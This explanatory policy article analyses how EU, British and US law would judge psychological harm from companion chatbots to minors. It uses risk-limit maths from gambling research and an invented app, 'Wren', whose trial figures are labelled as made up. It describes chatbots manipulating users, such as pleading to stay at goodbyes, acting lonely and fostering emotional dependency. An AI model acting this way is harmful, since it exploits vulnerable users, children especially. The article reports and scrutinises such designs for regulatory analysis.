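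The Commission also weighs benefits against harm. In another example, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission does not regard their temporary discomfort as significant harm, because the long-term gain to their health outweighs it.

For borderline cases, the European Commission's guidelines advise authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, since they carry the highest fines, but also recommend a precautionary approach to children and other vulnerable groups. One way to reconcile the two is to define exploitation narrowly but require less proof of harm when the users are children. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the prohibitions.

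### Why psychological harm is hard to fit

Financial harm shows up in bank statements and physical harm often shows up in medical records, but psychological harm may build up over hundreds of conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* applies the Act to Character.AI and argues that it deals poorly with systems that influence people's emotions over a long period. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), based partly on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, also finds gaps in EU law.

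The Commission accepts that psychological harm accumulates and is difficult to measure, so the problem lies more in proving this harm than in whether the Act covers it. To prove it, an authority would need to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different version of the AI system. Few authorities have run such a study.

Another criticism, made in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, is that "purposeful" manipulation is hard to prove because the evidence is in internal documents that companies won't volunteer. This is largely not a problem under the Commission's reading, since an authority could rely on audits and trials instead. It would be a serious problem if a court took "purposeful" more literally.

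### What the proposed EU laws would change

The Commission has proposed two laws that would make some of this proof unnecessary. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and national governments may change both.

The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would regulate the design of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). An authority would apparently not have to show that significant harm followed. Providers would also have to assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards.

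Dependency is hard to tell from ordinary attachment. A child may confide in a chatbot every day and be all right. Roeingh suggests that the worrying signs include a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, claims to be irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Because existing dependence questionnaires have no established cut-off for children, companies would have to predict an outcome that researchers can't yet measure well.

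The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The evidence for this rule is weak so far. Memory made no difference to how close adults felt to a chatbot over five days, and had few effects over a month. Children might respond differently, but there is stronger evidence against letting chatbots plead with users who try to say goodbye. The proposal also doesn't expressly address training, so a company could remove memory and keep training its chatbot to maximise engagement.

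Very small companies would be exempt from monitoring after launch. This could be a large gap, because the companion apps that earned revenue in the first half of 2025 averaged only about $240,000 each.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms, but it would set no minimum age for chatbots. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions whether the proposal reflects how children use AI, citing a survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Parents underestimated how often children of this age used it, with 26% saying at least weekly, compared with 40% of the children themselves.

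The Digital Fairness Act, an update to consumer law proposed in November 2026, would ban loot boxes for minors and prohibit any trader from running an interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its test of vulnerability is wider than the AI Act's. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the test covers credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recently widowed adult might therefore qualify, but a mildly lonely adult probably would not.

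Some of the proposal's protections would apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to check whether users are vulnerable. For example, the proposal would restrict harmful personalised prices for customers a company knows to be vulnerable, so a company that monitors its users for signs of crisis could take on duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

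Some existing EU rules also have a lower threshold than Article 5. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures for their safety. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. However, few companion apps legally count as online platforms, so the Act does not cover most of them.

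### British and American tests

Britain's Online Safety Act lists some types of harmful content by name, and treats other content as harmful to children if it presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". This test accounts for scale as well as severity, but "appreciable" is no more exact than "significant". The Act also focuses on content, so it suits a message encouraging self-harm better than a chatbot that spends a year pleading with a user to stay whenever they say goodbye. The British government plans an age gate for chatbots that simulate sexual relationships, and limits on similar "intimate functionalities" for under-18s in other chatbots (Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*).

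In the United States, federal law treats a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This is the only one of these tests that explicitly requires weighing benefits. Newer American rules mostly require particular features and don't require proof of harm. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, block sexually explicit content for minors and remind them to take breaks, according to Rogers (2026). Among US Senate bills, the *GUARD Act* (2026) would add age verification and the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would add independent audits. Such rules are easier to enforce, but a company can follow all of them and still run an app that makes teenagers miserable.

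### How gambling researchers set limits

Gambling researchers have tried to set numerical limits for safe use. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's 2021 guidelines advise people to spend no more than 1% of their household's pre-tax income on gambling, gamble on no more than four days a month, and avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. The guidelines draw on surveys of more than 60,000 gamblers in eight countries.

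Limits like these come from risk curves, which show how the share of people harmed rises with the amount they gamble. A common method is to test several limits and count the harmed people who fall below each one and the unharmed people who fall above it. The best limit has the fewest of these mistakes overall, usually with each kind expressed as a percentage. In this invented survey of 10,000 gamblers, 310 have suffered harm.

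| Share of income spent | Gamblers | Share harmed | Harmed people above a limit at the bottom of this band | Unharmed people below that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 5,000 | 1% | – | – |
| 0.5–1% | 2,000 | 2% | 84% | 51% |
| 1–2% | 1,500 | 4% | 71% | 71% |
| 2–4% | 1,000 | 8% | 52% | 86% |
| Over 4% | 500 | 16% | 26% | 96% |

If missing harmed people is as bad as wrongly including unharmed ones, the best limit is 1% of income, because the last two columns have their highest total in that row. If missing harmed people counts twice as much, the best limit falls to 0.5%. The risk doubles from each band to the next, with no point at which gambling suddenly becomes dangerous.

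Critics of low-risk limits therefore have a point when they say there is no natural cut-off. Even with the 1% limit, 29% of harmed people fall below it, and 93% of people above it are unharmed. Most of the underlying surveys also collected data from each person only once, so they can't show that someone who cuts down to the limit will be safer.

The law often has to set a threshold where risk rises gradually. A speed limit is useful even though 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than 49. A similar limit on chatbot use could work as advice, or as a point at which to ask users how they are. It would be a poor legal definition of harm, because total use doesn't reliably indicate whether someone has been harmed.

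### Small averages and large numbers

A trial's average result can also mislead a regulator. Suppose harm scores follow a bell curve and researchers count anyone more than 2 SD above the usual average as seriously affected. Normally, 2.28% of people score that high. If an app raises everybody's score by 0.1 SD, which most researchers would call a tiny effect, the share rises to 2.87%. Among 10 million users, that is about 60,000 more people seriously affected.

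| What the app does to harm scores | Average change | Share beyond the cut-off | Extra people per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 SD | 2.28% | 0 |
| Raises everyone's by 0.1 SD | 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 60,000 |
| Raises those of 5% of users by 2 SD | 0.1 SD | 4.66% | 239,000 |
| Lowers some and raises others, so that scores vary 10% more | 0 SD | 3.45% | 118,000 |

The second and third rows have the same average change, but four times as many extra people pass the cut-off in the third. (This assumes that the unlucky 5% were typical users beforehand.) In the last row, the average doesn't change.

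Even a trial with reassuring results can be consistent with harm to many people. The British trial of warm chatbots, for example, couldn't rule out a harmful average shift of 0.05 SD, which would put about 28,000 more people in every 10 million beyond the cut-off.

However, the 60,000 people who passed the cut-off each became only 0.1 SD worse off, and most were already close to it, whereas the affected users in the third row became much worse off. Critics who quote the 60,000 as if the app had ruined that many lives overstate the harm, just as a company understates it by quoting only the average. Regulators should ask for both the number of users who pass the cut-off and the number whose own condition declined sharply.

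### A worked case

Wren is an invented companion app with a million users in the EU, 100,000 of them aged 13 to 17. When users say goodbye, it often replies that it will be lonely or has one more thing to say. In an invented trial, 3,200 teenagers who already use Wren agree to take part. For 12 weeks, half keep the ordinary version and half get one without these replies. Afterwards, everyone gets the version without them.

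The table applies the AI Act's test for exploiting a vulnerability due to age.

| Legal question | Evidence | Study that supplies it | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Wren exploit age? | It pleads after 60% of goodbyes from simulated schoolchildren and 40% from matching adults | Paired audit | Is a 20-point gap exploitation? |
| Does it materially distort behaviour? | Teenagers stay ten minutes or more after 35% of goodbyes with the pleas and 15% without | Usage logs from the trial | Is this a substantial effect? |
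| Is there a causal link to harm? | Wellbeing ends up 0.10 SD lower with the pleas (plausible range 0.03 to 0.17) | Trial | Very little |
| How severe is the harm? | Wellbeing drops sharply in 6% of teenagers with the pleas and 4% without | Trial, with "sharply" defined in advance | Is a sharp drop on a questionnaire serious enough? |
| Does it accumulate? | Teenagers lose 20 minutes of sleep per school night | Sleep diaries | When do small losses become a large one? |
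| What is its scale? | About 2,000 extra sharp drops among 100,000 teenagers | Trial result and the company's user count | Do the volunteers resemble other users? |
| Are some users more vulnerable? | The effect is 0.26 SD in teenagers who were lonely at the start and 0.06 SD in the rest | Comparison planned before the trial | How much extra weight should lonely teenagers get? |
| Does it last? | Twelve weeks after the pleas stop, the gap is 0.03 SD (−0.04 to 0.10) | Follow-up survey | Is a bad term at school "short-term"? |
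| Could the company have foreseen it? | An earlier A/B test had shown longer late-night chats among teenagers | Company records | What should a careful company have concluded? |

The evidence on causation is strong because it comes from a randomised trial. The case is weakest on severity and duration, because the harm seems mostly reversible and a trial of this size would have too few suicide attempts or hospital admissions to show whether the pleas affect them. Wren's lawyers would say that the Act wasn't written to prevent a slightly lower questionnaire score and a few late nights.

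It is also unclear whether harm must be "reasonably likely" for each user or across all users. The pleas add only about a 2% chance of a sharp drop for each teenager, which most people would call unlikely, but across 100,000 teenagers it is almost certain that some will suffer one. The European Commission seems to favour counting across all users. In its example of a wellbeing chatbot that encourages dangerous exercise, it is enough that "certain users" can be expected to follow the advice and come to serious harm.

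The legal question is what harm the pleas caused. Wren might also reply that its users are no worse off than teenagers with no companion app, but that would probably be irrelevant even if it were true.

An authority would have a good but not certain case against the pleas. The case would be stronger if the gap in wellbeing had persisted after the pleas stopped. It would be weaker if the audit had found that Wren pleads equally with everyone, because the authority would then have to use the prohibition on manipulation and show that the pleas impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The authority would also have to do this in a case about lonely adults. Under the proposed KIDS Act, it wouldn't have to argue about severity but would need evidence of likely emotional dependency, which this trial didn't measure.

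### How cautious to be with minors

Waiting for conclusive proof could leave children exposed to a harmful design for years. Acting too early could take away something that helps them. A simple rule shows how the two risks compare. If H is the harm that a restriction would prevent if the design is harmful, and C is what users would lose if it is harmless, then the restriction is worthwhile when:

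probability that the design is harmful > C / (C + H)

If C is a tenth of H, a 9% chance of harm is enough to justify acting. If C and H are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. Nobody can measure C and H exactly, but the rule explains why some restrictions need stronger evidence than others. Users would lose almost nothing if Wren's pleas were removed, so fairly weak evidence would justify removing them. Banning teenagers from Wren would need much stronger evidence, because some of them may benefit from it.

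The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes banning AI companions for minors. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans block legitimate uses, require intrusive age checks and often cover general-purpose chatbots as well. These are good objections to a blanket ban. Many teenagers use the same chatbot for homework and for comfort, and those who lose one service can move to another with weaker safeguards. Some chatbots designed for emotional support can also help. The Flourish app reduced loneliness in the Flourish trial, though the participants were college students.

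The objections are much weaker against narrower rules, such as a ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay. ITIF itself recommends targeted safeguards, parental controls and teaching children about unhealthy relationships with technology. But parents can't switch off a manipulative reply they don't know about, and the French survey suggests that many don't know how often their children use AI. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) also advises against regulating time limits. There is too little evidence on time limits to support either side, but a randomised trial could test them cheaply.

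Precaution could also mean changing who has to produce the evidence. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the KIDS Act would make technology companies prove that their services are safe by design. This is reasonable for features such as pleading goodbyes, because companies can run trials far more easily than outside researchers. But a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose a weak comparison or a short trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) therefore calls for independently verified protections.

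When the evidence is uncertain, a regulator can restrict a feature for a fixed period and require a trial before deciding whether to make the restriction permanent. Before the trial begins, it should publish the result that would lead it to lift the restriction. For Wren, it might lift the restriction if a large enough trial ruled out more than one extra sharp decline per 200 teenagers. The number would still be a judgement, but the company and its critics could argue about it before either knew which side it would favour.
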